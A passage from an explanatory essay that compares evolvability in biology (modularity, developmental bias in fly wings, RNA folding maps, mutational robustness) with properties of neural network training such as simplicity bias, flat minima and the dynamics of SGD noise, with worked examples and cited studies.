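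The method also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary training to reach the same ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights have a recognisable function on their own. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, it remains hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

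### Which biological causes carry over

Ordinary training shares some of the conditions that produce modules in the biological models, but not all:

| Cause in the biological models | Counterpart in ordinary training |
|---|---|
| A cost for each connection | A loose one: penalties on large weights |
| Several patterns required at once | A close one: batches that mix many tasks |
| Goals that change as a whole, back and forth | None |
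| Extinction of lineages that adapt slowly | None within a single run |

Weight decay, the usual penalty on weights, shrinks large weights but removes few connections. It resembles the squared penalty in the two-input model, and that penalty favoured the non-modular solution when the goal stayed constant.

Mixed tasks are more promising. Kashtan and colleagues analysed very rapid alternation by averaging fitness over both goals, and a batch containing examples of both averages the loss in the same way. The weights in their model also move up the fitness gradient, just as gradient descent moves weights down the loss gradient. So a simple network trained on both goals together, with a little weight decay, would reach the same modular solution without switching goals.

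This works because one set of weights can satisfy both goals. In the logic circuits, the same inputs sometimes require "yes" under one goal and "no" under the other. A lineage that faces these goals in turn can evolve a circuit that is easy to rewire, but a network trained on a mixture of them must be able to meet either goal at any moment, and it needs a cue in its input indicating which one applies. Mixed training therefore favors networks that can switch between modules with their weights fixed, but not networks that are easy to retrain.

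## Developmental bias and the bias of networks towards simple functions

Modularity affects which traits change together. It is one source of developmental bias, the tendency of development to produce some variants more often than others in response to mutations or other disturbances. *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space* distinguishes this bias from an absolute constraint, under which mutations can't produce certain phenotypes at all.

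Biologists disagree about the term "developmental bias". *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* objects to it, arguing that nobody should imagine a full range of phenotypes and then be surprised when development produces only some of them. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* defends the word "bias" in a limited sense, on the grounds that some phenotypes are more likely than others even if every mutation is equally likely.

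### How to measure the bias

The variation in a wild population is a poor guide to developmental bias, because selection has already removed some of the variants. Biologists instead have to look at what development produces when something disturbs it.

One method is to let new mutations build up in inbred lines and measure the resulting differences. This gives the mutational covariance matrix, *M*, a table of how much variance new mutations add to each trait per generation and how much they make each pair of traits vary together.

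Another method compares the two sides of one animal. A fly's left and right wings share genes and surroundings, so random differences between them must come from noise in development. In *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, Rohner and Berger (2023) measured both wings of 87 male black scavenger flies, *Sepsis punctum*, and summarised the differences in a developmental covariance matrix, *D*. Unlike *M*, *D* doesn't depend on which genes mutate most often.

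A wing with only two traits, length and width, shows how to read such a matrix. Suppose that

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

New mutations add a variance of 5 to each trait, and the 4s mean that they tend to change both in the same direction. The variance in any direction *v* is

$$\frac{v^{T} M v}{|v|^2}$$

For wings that get longer and wider together, *v* is (1, 1) and the variance is (5 + 4 + 4 + 5)/2 = 9. For wings that get longer and narrower, *v* is (1, −1) and the variance is (5 − 4 − 4 + 5)/2 = 1. Mutations therefore produce nine times as much variance in overall size as in proportions. If the genetic variation in the population has the same pattern, equally strong selection will change size nine times as fast as proportions.

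### Fly wings over 185 million years

If bias matters in the long run, species should differ most in the directions that mutations favour. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, tested this on more than 50,000 wings. They measured *M* in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and compared it with the differences among 112 species of its family, which have been diverging for at least 40 million years. The two matched closely, and divergence was almost exactly proportional to mutational variance, with a slope of 1.02 on logarithmic scales.

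Rohner and Berger found that *D* in *Sepsis punctum* predicted divergence within the species' own family well. It predicted divergence in the fruit fly family less well. The two families separated about 64 million years ago.

*Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (Rohner and Berger, 2025) then extended the comparison to 185 million years, using photographs and drawings of wings from more than 900 species. The correlation with divergence among families was 0.89 for *M* and 0.87 for *D*. The table gives the squares of these correlations so that all the results are on the same scale.

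| Bias measured in | Divergence among | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| *D. melanogaster* (*M*) | 112 species of the fruit fly family | 0.92 |
| *S. punctum* (*D*) | 36 species and subspecies of its own family | 0.77 |
| *S. punctum* (*D*) | The fruit fly family | 0.38 |
| *D. melanogaster* (*M*) | 43 fly families | 0.79 |
| *S. punctum* (*D*) | 43 fly families | 0.76 |

Here *R*² measures how well the variance that development or mutation produces in each direction predicts the variance among species in that direction. It does not indicate which way a particular lineage will go, because a variance has no sign.

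The match is also weaker over short periods. Populations of *S. punctum* from different latitudes differ in wing shape, probably because they have adapted to different climates. The direction of this difference has only 14% of the variance in *D*, compared with 5% for an average random direction. The effect of temperature on wing shape showed no significant match.

Wings may be unusual because they evolve so slowly, but *Variation in mutational (co)variances* cites a similar match for the size of nematode worm embryos over 100 million years.

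### Did the bias steer evolution?

The simplest explanation is that evolution goes slowly where variation is scarce, but variation in fly wings doesn't seem scarce. Houle and colleagues calculated that mutation creates as much variance in 187 generations (less than 20 years, at ten generations a year) as evolution produced among species in a million years.

Supply could still be the limit if most mutations that alter the wing also do harm elsewhere in the body. Rohner and Berger (2025) looked for such harm in 71 lines of *S. punctum*. They found no relationship between wing shape and lifespan, survival or three other components of fitness, though they acknowledge that the experiment could have missed a subtle one. Wing shape also hadn't evolved faster in the directions with more developmental variance.

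Alternatively, past selection may have shaped the bias. Suppose larger wings work well only if certain veins also move. Selection would keep favouring that combination, and development might evolve until random disturbances tended to produce it. This resembles the gene-network models in which selection strengthens connections between traits it favours together.

Rohner and Berger prefer this explanation, and they found that wing shape changes with size across species along the main directions of *D*. But when they removed the effect of size, the correlations with divergence fell only to 0.82 for *M* and 0.79 for *D*, so scaling with size can't be the whole explanation.

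Saito, Tsuboi and Takahashi (2025), in *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships*, also argue that long-term evolution shaped development. Among the relationships they tested between variation and divergence, the strongest was between developmental noise in one species and 40 million years of divergence. They reason that if noise had caused the divergence, errors at each intermediate step should have weakened that relationship. But they also measured these two quantities most reliably, which could explain much of the result.

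Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes a newer model in which selection acts mainly on wing size. Most mutations that change a wing's shape also change its size, so selection on size removes many of them. Shape then evolves slowly, but still fastest in the directions in which mutation produces the most variation. This model requires neither a shortage of variation nor selection on combinations of traits.

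Cai's simulations reproduced the match between *M* and divergence. Of 25 wing traits in *D. melanogaster*, size has the least genetic variation relative to the supply of new mutations, which is some direct evidence that selection acts on it most strongly. In the simulations, selection on size slowed the evolution of shape about a hundredfold. The real slowdown is about ten-thousandfold, so either selection on size is stronger than in the simulations or something else also slows the evolution of shape.

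If Cai is right, the match between bias and divergence is not evidence on its own that selection improved evolvability. But the model doesn't explain where *M* came from. One hypothesis Cai discusses is that lineages adapt more readily if their mutations tend to fall in the direction the environment usually changes, so *M* gradually comes to match that direction. That would be a form of lineage selection, but the fly data don't test it.

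### Bias that comes from the map itself

Some bias can arise without any history of selection. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is a chain of four kinds of letter that folds when some letters pair with others. Biologists can treat the sequence as a genotype and the pattern of pairs as a phenotype, then compute the whole genotype–phenotype map for short chains.

*Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) describes the results for chains of 30 letters that use only G and C, of which there are about a billion. Only 10.4% of structures are frequent, meaning that more sequences than average fold into them, but over 93% of sequences fold into these structures. On average, a frequent structure therefore has more than 110 times as many sequences as a rare one. Having so many sequences can also make a structure robust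 to mutation.

Common phenotypes also tend to be simple. Suppose a genotype is a set of instructions written in 20 binary digits. If a simple shape requires particular values in only 5 of them, the other 15 can vary freely, and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 genotypes produce it. A complicated shape that requires 15 particular values has only 2⁵ = 32 genotypes. Random mutation will produce the simple shape far more often, even if selection doesn't favor simplicity.

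This bias can affect the outcome of selection, because a population may settle on a fairly good phenotype that arises often before a better but rarer one appears. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) found this in simulations with biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins used to illustrate natural selection. The biomorphs also showed a strong bias towards simple shapes.

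The bias in RNA comes from physics. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* argues that if evolution started again, the same range of RNA shapes would appear, whereas land vertebrates might end up with a different standard number of digits.

Maps that depend on gene regulation can themselves evolve. *Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution* compared two artificial gene circuits in *E. coli* that made the same stripe of gene activity by different mechanisms. Mutations produced different new patterns in each circuit. Two lineages that look the same can therefore differ in what they are likely to evolve into.

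### Random weights and simple functions

Neural networks have a similar map, from weights to behaviour. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls it the parameter–function map and studies it in a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function the network can compute is a list of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

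Valle Pérez and colleagues set a network's weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each setting produced. Some functions came up many times, though even one repeat would be extremely improbable if all functions were equally likely. They estimated that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression program could shorten their lists of answers a great deal. A list of 128 noes compresses to almost nothing, while a list made by tossing a coin hardly compresses at all. The results fit a general bound:

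$$P(f) \leq 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability of function *f*, *K*(*f*) is its estimated complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map. Earlier work had found that the same bound fits the RNA map. The bound predicts that any strong bias in a map will favour simple outputs, but it doesn't prove that the map is biased.

#### What happens when the bias is weaker

This doesn't yet show that the bias helps networks to generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether it does by changing the strength of the bias. In one type of network, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained networks with a strong or weak bias on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors on those, then tested them on the other 64.

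About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test. Networks with a strong bias did much better than those with a weak one when the target function was simple, but every network did poorly when the target was very complex. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern.

A small change in the bias matters because there are so many complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so 10 extra bits give about 1,000 times as many. If each of those functions is 1,000 times less likely, the two effects cancel and random weights are about equally likely to give any level of complexity. But if the probability halves only every two bits, each of those functions is 32 times less likely, and together they are 32 times more likely than the simpler ones. The network will then usually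 find a complex function that fits the training data by accident.

#### How much does gradient descent add?

Mingard and colleagues report that SGD finds particular functions about as often as random sampling of weights would if it kept only those that fit the training data. If so, the bias of trained networks towards simple functions comes mostly from how weights map to functions.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the answer depends on the amount of data. They estimated how well typical networks with perfect training scores would classify new images, and compared this with networks trained by gradient descent. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits:

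| Training images | Accuracy with random sampling | Accuracy with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Gradient descent more than doubled the accuracy with 30 images. Its advantage shrank as the data increased, but it was still 13.5 percentage points ahead with 600 images. So the map accounts for much of the accuracy, but gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own. These were small networks whose weights could take only two values, and the relative contributions of the map and gradient descent may differ in large models.

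Simplicity is also an imprecise explanation. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any method of prediction favours whatever is short in some system of description, so the explanation depends on which system a network's bias matches. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that nobody has proved that a simpler individual model will generalise better. It also cites evidence that the bias of one common type of network suits images but not tables of data. Mingard and colleagues' experiments are still good evidence that a bias towards simple functions helps when the target is simple.

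### Did the network bias evolve?

The bias towards simple functions is present when the weights are random, so training can't have produced it. It comes from the architecture and the way engineers set the initial weights, much as the bias in RNA comes from the laws of folding.

Engineers keep designs that generalise well and drop the rest, so they may have selected for a useful bias without knowing it. But a single run of gradient descent involves no such selection, because the architecture stays fixed.

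Training can change the bias around the network's current weights. *M* describes the variants that mutations produce from an existing fly, and its closest counterpart is the set of behaviours that small weight changes produce in a trained network. The two skull networks drew the same picture but varied in very different ways, much like the two gene circuits in *E. coli*. A study of how the bias of networks evolves would have to measure this local variation during training, because it can't be measured from random weights.

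### Is a learning procedure simple?

A bias towards simplicity might favour networks that learn from their input. For example, a network could find the last place where the current word appeared and predict the word that followed it. This rule takes one sentence to describe and works on texts the network has never seen, whereas memorising the same predictions would take a separate entry for each text.

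A bias towards short descriptions would favour a general learning procedure over memorisation only when the training data contain enough different tasks. Suppose the learning procedure takes 10,000 bits to describe, and storing the solution to one task takes 50 bits. Storing the solutions to 100 tasks takes 5,000 bits, so memorising is simpler. With 1,000 tasks, storage takes 50,000 bits, and the learning procedure is simpler.

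The experiments with small networks don't test this directly, because they measured how well a list of answers compresses, and a short procedure can produce answers that look random to a compression program. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) is more relevant because it concerns the length of the procedure itself. It argues that keeping the weights small, as weight decay does, strongly favours functions that a short program can compute.

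But a short program may still be hard for a particular network to express. A program can repeat one instruction a thousand times with little added length, while an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so it may need to learn the same step again in several of them. The same problem applies to the claim in the alignment literature that training favours compact optimisers.

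Mingard and colleagues also doubt that the bias at random weights explains the abilities of models like GPT-4. They think much of the recent progress probably comes from further biases that the training method adds.

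## Mutational robustness and flat minima

Mutational robustness is the share of mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. In RNA, many sequences fold into each common structure, so a mutation in one of them often doesn't change the structure. Robustness protects organisms from harmful mutations, but it seems bad for evolvability. If mutations seldom change the phenotype, selection has few new variants to act on, and a robust lineage should adapt slowly.

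In several experiments, viruses and proteins that were robust to mutation adapted faster than fragile ones. The reason matters for neural networks because SGD tends to settle in flat minima, which are settings of the weights where the error is low and small changes raise it only a little. A flat minimum resembles a robust genotype, so it might also be a good starting point for learning something new.

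### Neutral networks

A neutral network (unrelated to neural networks) is a set of genotypes that all produce the same phenotype and are linked by single mutations. A lineage can move through it one mutation at a time without changing its phenotype.

Andreas Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, used these networks to resolve the paradox. He studied RNA chains of 30 letters, in which each sequence has 90 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. A sequence is robust if many of its neighbours fold into the same structure, and evolvable if the rest fold into many different new ones. The paradox holds for single sequences: more robust sequences tend to be less evolvable (correlation −0.64), because if 60 neighbours keep the structure, only 30 are left to supply new ones.

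For a whole structure, Wagner averaged robustness over its sequences and counted every new structure within one mutation of any of them. These two measures were positively correlated, at 0.55. Robust structures tend to have much larger neutral networks, and different parts of a neutral network border on different structures. When Wagner pooled the new structures around 100 sequences from one network, typically 60% of the entries were distinct, compared with the 1% expected if every sequence bordered on the same structures. Each sequence of a robust structure has slightly fewer variants around it, but the structure has far more sequences.

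The measure itself produces part of this correlation, because Wagner multiplied the number of new structures by the size of the neutral network. His simulations avoid that problem. He started with populations of 500 identical sequences, gave each sequence one mutation per generation, and removed any that lost the original structure. After ten generations, populations with a common, robust structure could reach 2,118 new structures with one mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a rare, fragile one. Fewer mutants were removed from the robust populations, so they had spread further across their neutral networks.

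Robust structures give a population access to more variants at any one time only if its members have spread across different sequences. In populations of ten sequences with few mutations, the members were nearly always identical, so mutations could reach only the variants near one sequence at a time. Robust structures still gave access to more variants in total, but only over thousands of generations. The robustness of the starting structure also hardly affected how long a blind search took to reach a particular distant structure, because a typical search passed through 63 structures on the way and the properties of the first soon stopped mattering.

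### When robustness helps and when it hinders

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (2010), turned this idea into a model of an evolving population. It has six parameters:

- *N* is the number of individuals.
- *μ* is the chance that a new offspring carries a mutation.
- *q* is robustness, the share of mutations that are neutral.
- *K* is the number of new phenotypes that one genotype can reach by a single mutation.
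- *P* is the number of alternative phenotypes in the whole landscape.
- *f* is the share of a genotype's *K* reachable phenotypes that change after a neutral mutation. In the basic model it is 1, so each neutral mutation brings a completely new set.

At first all the alternative phenotypes are lethal. Then the environment changes and one of them becomes the best. The model gives the average time until an individual with that phenotype appears.

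Suppose *N* is 10,000 and *μ* is 0.001, so the population gains ten mutations per generation. If *K* and *P* are both 100, every genotype can reach the new phenotype directly, and robustness only lengthens the wait. The expected wait is 10 generations when *q* is 0, 20 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9.

If *K* is only 5, a genotype has a 5% chance of having the new phenotype within reach. Draghi and colleagues call such genotypes adaptable. When *q* is close to zero, nearly every mutation kills, the population stays almost uniform, and it probably contains no adaptable individuals at all. Neutral mutations create them at a rate of

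$$N \mu q \frac{K}{P}$$

per generation. Each adaptable individual then has a chance of

$$\frac{\mu (1-q)}{K}$$

of producing the new phenotype each time it reproduces. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the first number by five and cuts the second by less than half. Raising it again, from 0.5 to 0.9, less than doubles the first and divides the second by five. Adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate level of robustness.

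The best level of robustness rises as *K* gets smaller relative to *P*. Robustness helps less in larger populations and at higher mutation rates, where adaptable individuals are less scarce.

For RNA chains of 40 letters, Draghi and colleagues estimated that *K* is about 19 and *P* is more than 60,000, so real maps can easily meet the condition that *K* is smaller than *P*. They put *f* at about 0.3, which means that a neutral mutation leaves most of the reachable phenotypes the same. Robustness could still speed up adaptation, but this overlap slows the discovery of new phenotypes. *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2016) compared models of RNA and protein folding with maps that assigned phenotypes to genotypes at random. In the folding models, neighbours on a neutral network could reach more similar sets of phenotypes than in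 the random maps. But similar genotypes also shared a phenotype far more often, and large neutral networks could not form without that clustering.

### Tests in viruses and proteins

An early test used φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008) exposed populations to heat shocks and found that those founded by robust viruses evolved greater resistance than those founded by fragile ones. Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, also found that robust populations adapted faster to repeated shocks at 45°C. Draghi and colleagues caution against comparing only a high and a low level of robustness, since their model predicts that the benefit peaks at an intermediate level.

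Proteins show a second way robustness can help evolvability. Many mutations make a protein less stable, and an unstable protein may fail to fold. *Protein stability promotes evolvability* reports that mutants of an extra-stable version of the enzyme cytochrome P450 were more likely to have new or improved functions than mutants of a less stable version. Some useful mutations were so destabilising that only the extra-stable version could tolerate them.

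The yellow fluorescent proteins that evolved towards green in Wagner's laboratory are a clearer case, because the more robust populations had *less* genetic diversity. *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability* (Zheng, Guo and Wagner, 2020) attributes the change of colour to two mutations. Neither was more common in the robust populations when selection for green began, and one was rarer. But other mutations arose about 412 times as often as these two, so a protein that gained a green mutation usually carried others, many of them harmful. Robust proteins could tolerate the damage. This benefit doesn't require a population to be spread over a neutral network.

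Population spread affects whether robustness evolves. In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) evolved P450 while requiring only that it keep at least 75% of its original activity. In one population, they tested 435 mutants per generation and kept all that worked. In 22 other lines, they kept a single sequence, tested one mutant at a time, and returned to the old sequence if the mutant failed.

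About 48% of the starting protein's mutants worked. By the end, this share was 50% in the large population and 39% in the single-sequence lines. There was only one large population, but the result matched the theory. In a large population, sequences with many working neighbours leave more surviving descendants, so the population shifts towards the robust part of its neutral network. A single sequence competes with no others, so if it reaches a fragile part of the network, most of its mutants fail and it stays there.

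### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, robustness can even beat a faster rate of reproduction, an effect called survival of the flattest. A population with one trait, *y*, shows how. Let fitness be

$$h \, e^{-y^2/2s^2}$$

where *h* is the height of the fitness peak and *s* is its width. Each generation, mutation adds a random change with variance σ² to every offspring's trait.

Selection narrows the population's spread and mutation widens it. If the variance before selection is *V*, selection reduces it to *Vs*²/(*V* + *s*²), and mutation then adds σ². The two balance when

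$$V = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sqrt{\sigma^4 + 4\sigma^2 s^2}}{2}$$

and mean fitness is then

$$h\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+V}}$$

The table compares a tall, narrow peak (*h* = 1, *s* = 1) with a lower, wider one (*h* = 0.8, *s* = 3). *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for any number of traits, in which the square root is raised to the power of the number of traits. The last row uses this formula for ten traits.

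| Size of mutations (σ) | Traits | Mean fitness on the tall peak | Mean fitness on the wide peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

With one trait and small mutations, the lineage on the tall peak grows faster. With large mutations, too many of its offspring land far from the optimum, and the lineage on the wide peak grows about 10% faster per generation. The advantage switches at a σ of about 0.69. With ten traits, the lineage on the wide peak grows faster even when mutations are small, because each offspring can be slightly off in all ten traits.

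Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, produced this reversal with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. The faster-growing population won in normal conditions, but the slower one won when the researchers added enough of a chemical that causes mutations. A second chemical also shifted the competition in the slower population's favor. The slower population won despite carrying more mutations than its rival. The researchers estimated that a typical harmful mutation reduced its fitness by about 6%, compared with 44% for the faster one.

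The lineage on the wide peak wins because more of its offspring survive now, and this advantage does not depend on any future environment. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* therefore treats robustness as a component of ordinary fitness and objects to contrasting "flattest" with "fittest".

### Why SGD leaves sharp minima

A single network resembles Bloom and colleagues' single-sequence lines more than their large population, but SGD still favours robust regions because its noise can push the network out of a sharp minimum.

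Suppose a network fits both its training examples perfectly when one weight has a certain value, and let *w* be the weight minus that value. The first example's loss doesn't depend on the weight, and the second's has slope 30*w*. The average slope is 15*w*, so with a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent turns *w* into *w* − 1.5*w* = −0.5*w*. The weight's distance from the perfect value halves at every step, so the weight converges to it.

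SGD with one example per batch, by contrast, leaves the minimum. The first example doesn't change *w*, while the second turns it into *w* − 3*w* = −2*w*, so the distance from the minimum doubles about every other step. If the minimum were flatter and the second example's slope were only 10*w*, that example would bring *w* straight to zero and the network would stay.

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, showed that something similar happens in networks with many weights. The noise is concentrated in the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and it grows with the loss. Near a sharp minimum, a small displacement raises the loss, which increases the noise, which pushes the network further away. They proved that SGD can remain at a minimum only if

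$$\|H\|_F \leq \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}}$$

*H* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and ‖*H*‖<sub>*F*</sub>, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sharpness. *B* is the batch size, η is the learning rate, and μ₀ measures how strongly the noise aligns with the sharp directions. Doubling the learning rate halves the maximum sharpness for SGD, as does cutting the batch size to a quarter. This limit doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network.

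The proof assumes a squared-error loss and a network that fits every training example exactly. Wu and colleagues proved this alignment of the noise only for simple models, but they also observed it in nonlinear networks and tested their predictions on standard image classifiers. Language models use a different loss and don't predict every token perfectly, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

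The learning rate and the batch noise act roughly as σ does for organisms, since larger disturbances rule out narrower peaks. The mechanisms differ in that a lineage on a narrow fitness peak loses many of its offspring, while in training a single network moves elsewhere.

### Closer links between SGD and evolution

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) tried to make the connection exact in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*. They studied algorithms that make random changes to a network's weights, test each one separately, and keep the best. They proved that as the changes shrink and the number of trials grows without limit, the chosen change approaches the SGD step for the same batch.

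That result holds in a limit that real searches are far from. In a network with 1,000 weights, fewer than one random direction in ten million lies within even 80 degrees of the gradient. The proof also covers only the direction of a single step, so it doesn't show that the two methods end up in equally flat regions.

Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, found a more specific parallel. In their model, each individual meets one of 100 versions of the environment, chosen afresh every generation, much as antibody-producing cells meet different fragments of a virus. Some features matter in every version and others only in some. A generalist genotype does slightly worse on average than a specialist, but its performance varies less between versions.

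Uneven fitness makes reproduction more of a lottery. The effect is roughly to shrink the population from *N* to

$$\frac{N}{1 + V/\bar{f}^{\,2}}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is mean fitness and *V* is now the variance in fitness between environments. If that variance is a quarter of the squared mean, a population of 128 behaves like one of about 102. Populations of specialists therefore fluctuate more and break up more often, while populations of generalists tend to stay as they are. In the simulations, a population of 128 contained many more generalists than one evolving in a single averaged environment.

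It also contained flatter genotypes, whose neighbours had similar average fitness. The equations include no reward for flatness, but genotypes with steady fitness lie in flat regions of this landscape, so selection for steady fitness also produced flatness. Ferretti and colleagues compare the process to SGD noise, but the effect was strongest at intermediate population sizes, and the comparison applies to batches that each contain a single kind of data. Language models are usually trained on mixed batches, which hide the differences that drive the effect.

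### Flatness depends on the scale of the weights

A network can become sharper without changing what it does. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight *u* and passes on the result if it is positive, and a second weight, *v*, then multiplies that result. If both weights are 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Changing *u* to 10 and *v* to 0.1 leaves the output the same for this and every other input.

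But adding 0.1 to *v* changes the first network's output to 1.1 and the second's to 2. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. The second network is a hundred times as sharp by this test, though the two compute the same function, so flatness measured this way can't by itself explain why one network generalises better than another. Kucharavy and colleagues also cite counter-examples to the idea that flat minima generalise better, and argue that flatness has more to do with redundancy, meaning that a network can recognise the same feature in several ways.

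Wu and colleagues note that some researchers adjust their measures of flatness for the size of the weights. Unadjusted flatness still matters for stability because SGD updates the actual weights, and a given learning rate can push the second network out of a minimum where the first would stay. Biologists have less trouble with units because changing a single DNA letter is a natural step. Networks have no natural unit, so anyone comparing the flatness of two networks needs to state the scale used.

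### Easier to adapt, or only more stable?

SGD's tendency to find flat minima is good evidence that trained networks are stable when training disturbs their weights. It is much weaker evidence that they adapt well to further training, because flatness measures how the loss on the old task responds to changes in the weights, while the speed of learning a new task depends on the slope of the new task's loss.

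Suppose engineers retrain a chess model on a version of chess in which knights move differently. If a weight affects neither version, the loss is perfectly flat in that direction, but changing the weight doesn't help the model learn the new rule. Changing a weight that strongly affects knight moves may be the quickest way to learn it, even though the loss for ordinary chess is sharp in that direction. The original paradox applies here too, since behaviour that small changes hardly affect may take many small changes to alter.

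Organisms largely escape the paradox because they evolve in populations. A robust population spreads over its neutral network, and some members happen to be one mutation away from a useful phenotype. An ordinary training run has only one network, with one set of weights at a time. It can wander through a flat region, like Wagner's small populations, but it doesn't keep copies of its earlier weights. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the noise also fades as the loss approaches zero, so the wandering eventually stops.

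A network may need that spread less, however, because gradient descent mostly doesn't have the search problem that robustness solves. Draghi and colleagues' populations had to wait for an adaptable individual because mutation is blind, whereas the gradient gives the useful direction for every weight at once.

Tolerance of damage, the benefit that Zheng and colleagues found, is more likely to carry over. Learning the new knight moves will also change weights that ordinary chess relies on, and a flat network should lose less of its old skill. Engineers could then use larger steps or train for longer without ruining the model, even if it learned no more from each step than before. To separate the two effects, researchers could train networks with equal loss but different flatness on the same new task at the same learning rate, and record how quickly they learn it and how much of the old task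 they forget.

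## Whether gradient training favours adaptability

A flat minimum may protect old skills during retraining, but this doesn't make a new task quick to learn. *The Red Queen's Race in Weight Space*, a short post, treats evolvability as the separate property of being "very close to a low-loss solution of the new distribution", and asks whether SGD favours networks with this property.

### Adaptability that the loss doesn't measure

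A network with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows why the ordinary loss may not favour adaptability. The network multiplies its input by both weights. In half its tasks the right answer is the input, and in the other half it is minus the input, but nothing in the input indicates which task applies. The best output on average is zero, which the network produces whenever *u* is 0, whatever the value of *v*.

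Suppose engineers then train it further on one of the tasks, with an input of 1, a right answer of 1 and a loss of ½(*uv* − 1)². If *v* is 1, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves *u* from 0 to 0.1 and removes a tenth of the error. If *v* and *u* both start at 0, the slope is zero for both weights and the network never learns. The two networks had the same loss before this further training, so that loss gave gradient descent no basis for favouring the adaptable one.

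*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) gives a larger example, in which each task is to reproduce a sine wave with its own height and starting point. These waves average to a flat line, so training on all of them together teaches the network to output zero, which many settings of the weights do. Methods that train for quick learning found settings from which the network could closely reproduce a whole new wave after 32 gradient steps on ten of its points.

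### The second-order effect of SGD

Taking SGD steps in sequence could also reward adaptability, though less obviously. Suppose SGD takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients at the starting weights. To first order in the learning rate $\eta$, the two steps move the weights by $-\eta(g_A + g_B)$, the same as a single step on the summed gradients. This first-order change doesn't depend on whether learning from A makes it easier to learn from B.

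But the step on A also changes the slope that batch B will have. If $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, the slope changes by about $-\eta H_B g_A$, which adds $\eta^2 H_B g_A$ to the total movement. Taking the batches in the opposite order adds $\eta^2 H_A g_B$ instead. Averaged over the two orders, the movement is

$$-\eta(g_A + g_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \, \nabla(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

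The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A step on A then also lowers B's loss, by about $\eta \, g_A \cdot g_B$. The extra term pushes the weights towards regions where a step on one batch lowers the other's loss more, which looks like a small built-in reward for being easy to improve.

#### The answer depends on the comparison

The reward appears because the calculation compares SGD with one combined step. Another natural standard is gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent would follow if its steps were infinitely small. Over the same distance, the flow has a second-order term of its own, $\tfrac{1}{4}\eta^2 \nabla |g_A + g_B|^2$. Subtracting it from SGD's term cancels the dot product and leaves

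$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\eta^2 \, \nabla\left(|g_A|^2 + |g_B|^2\right)$$

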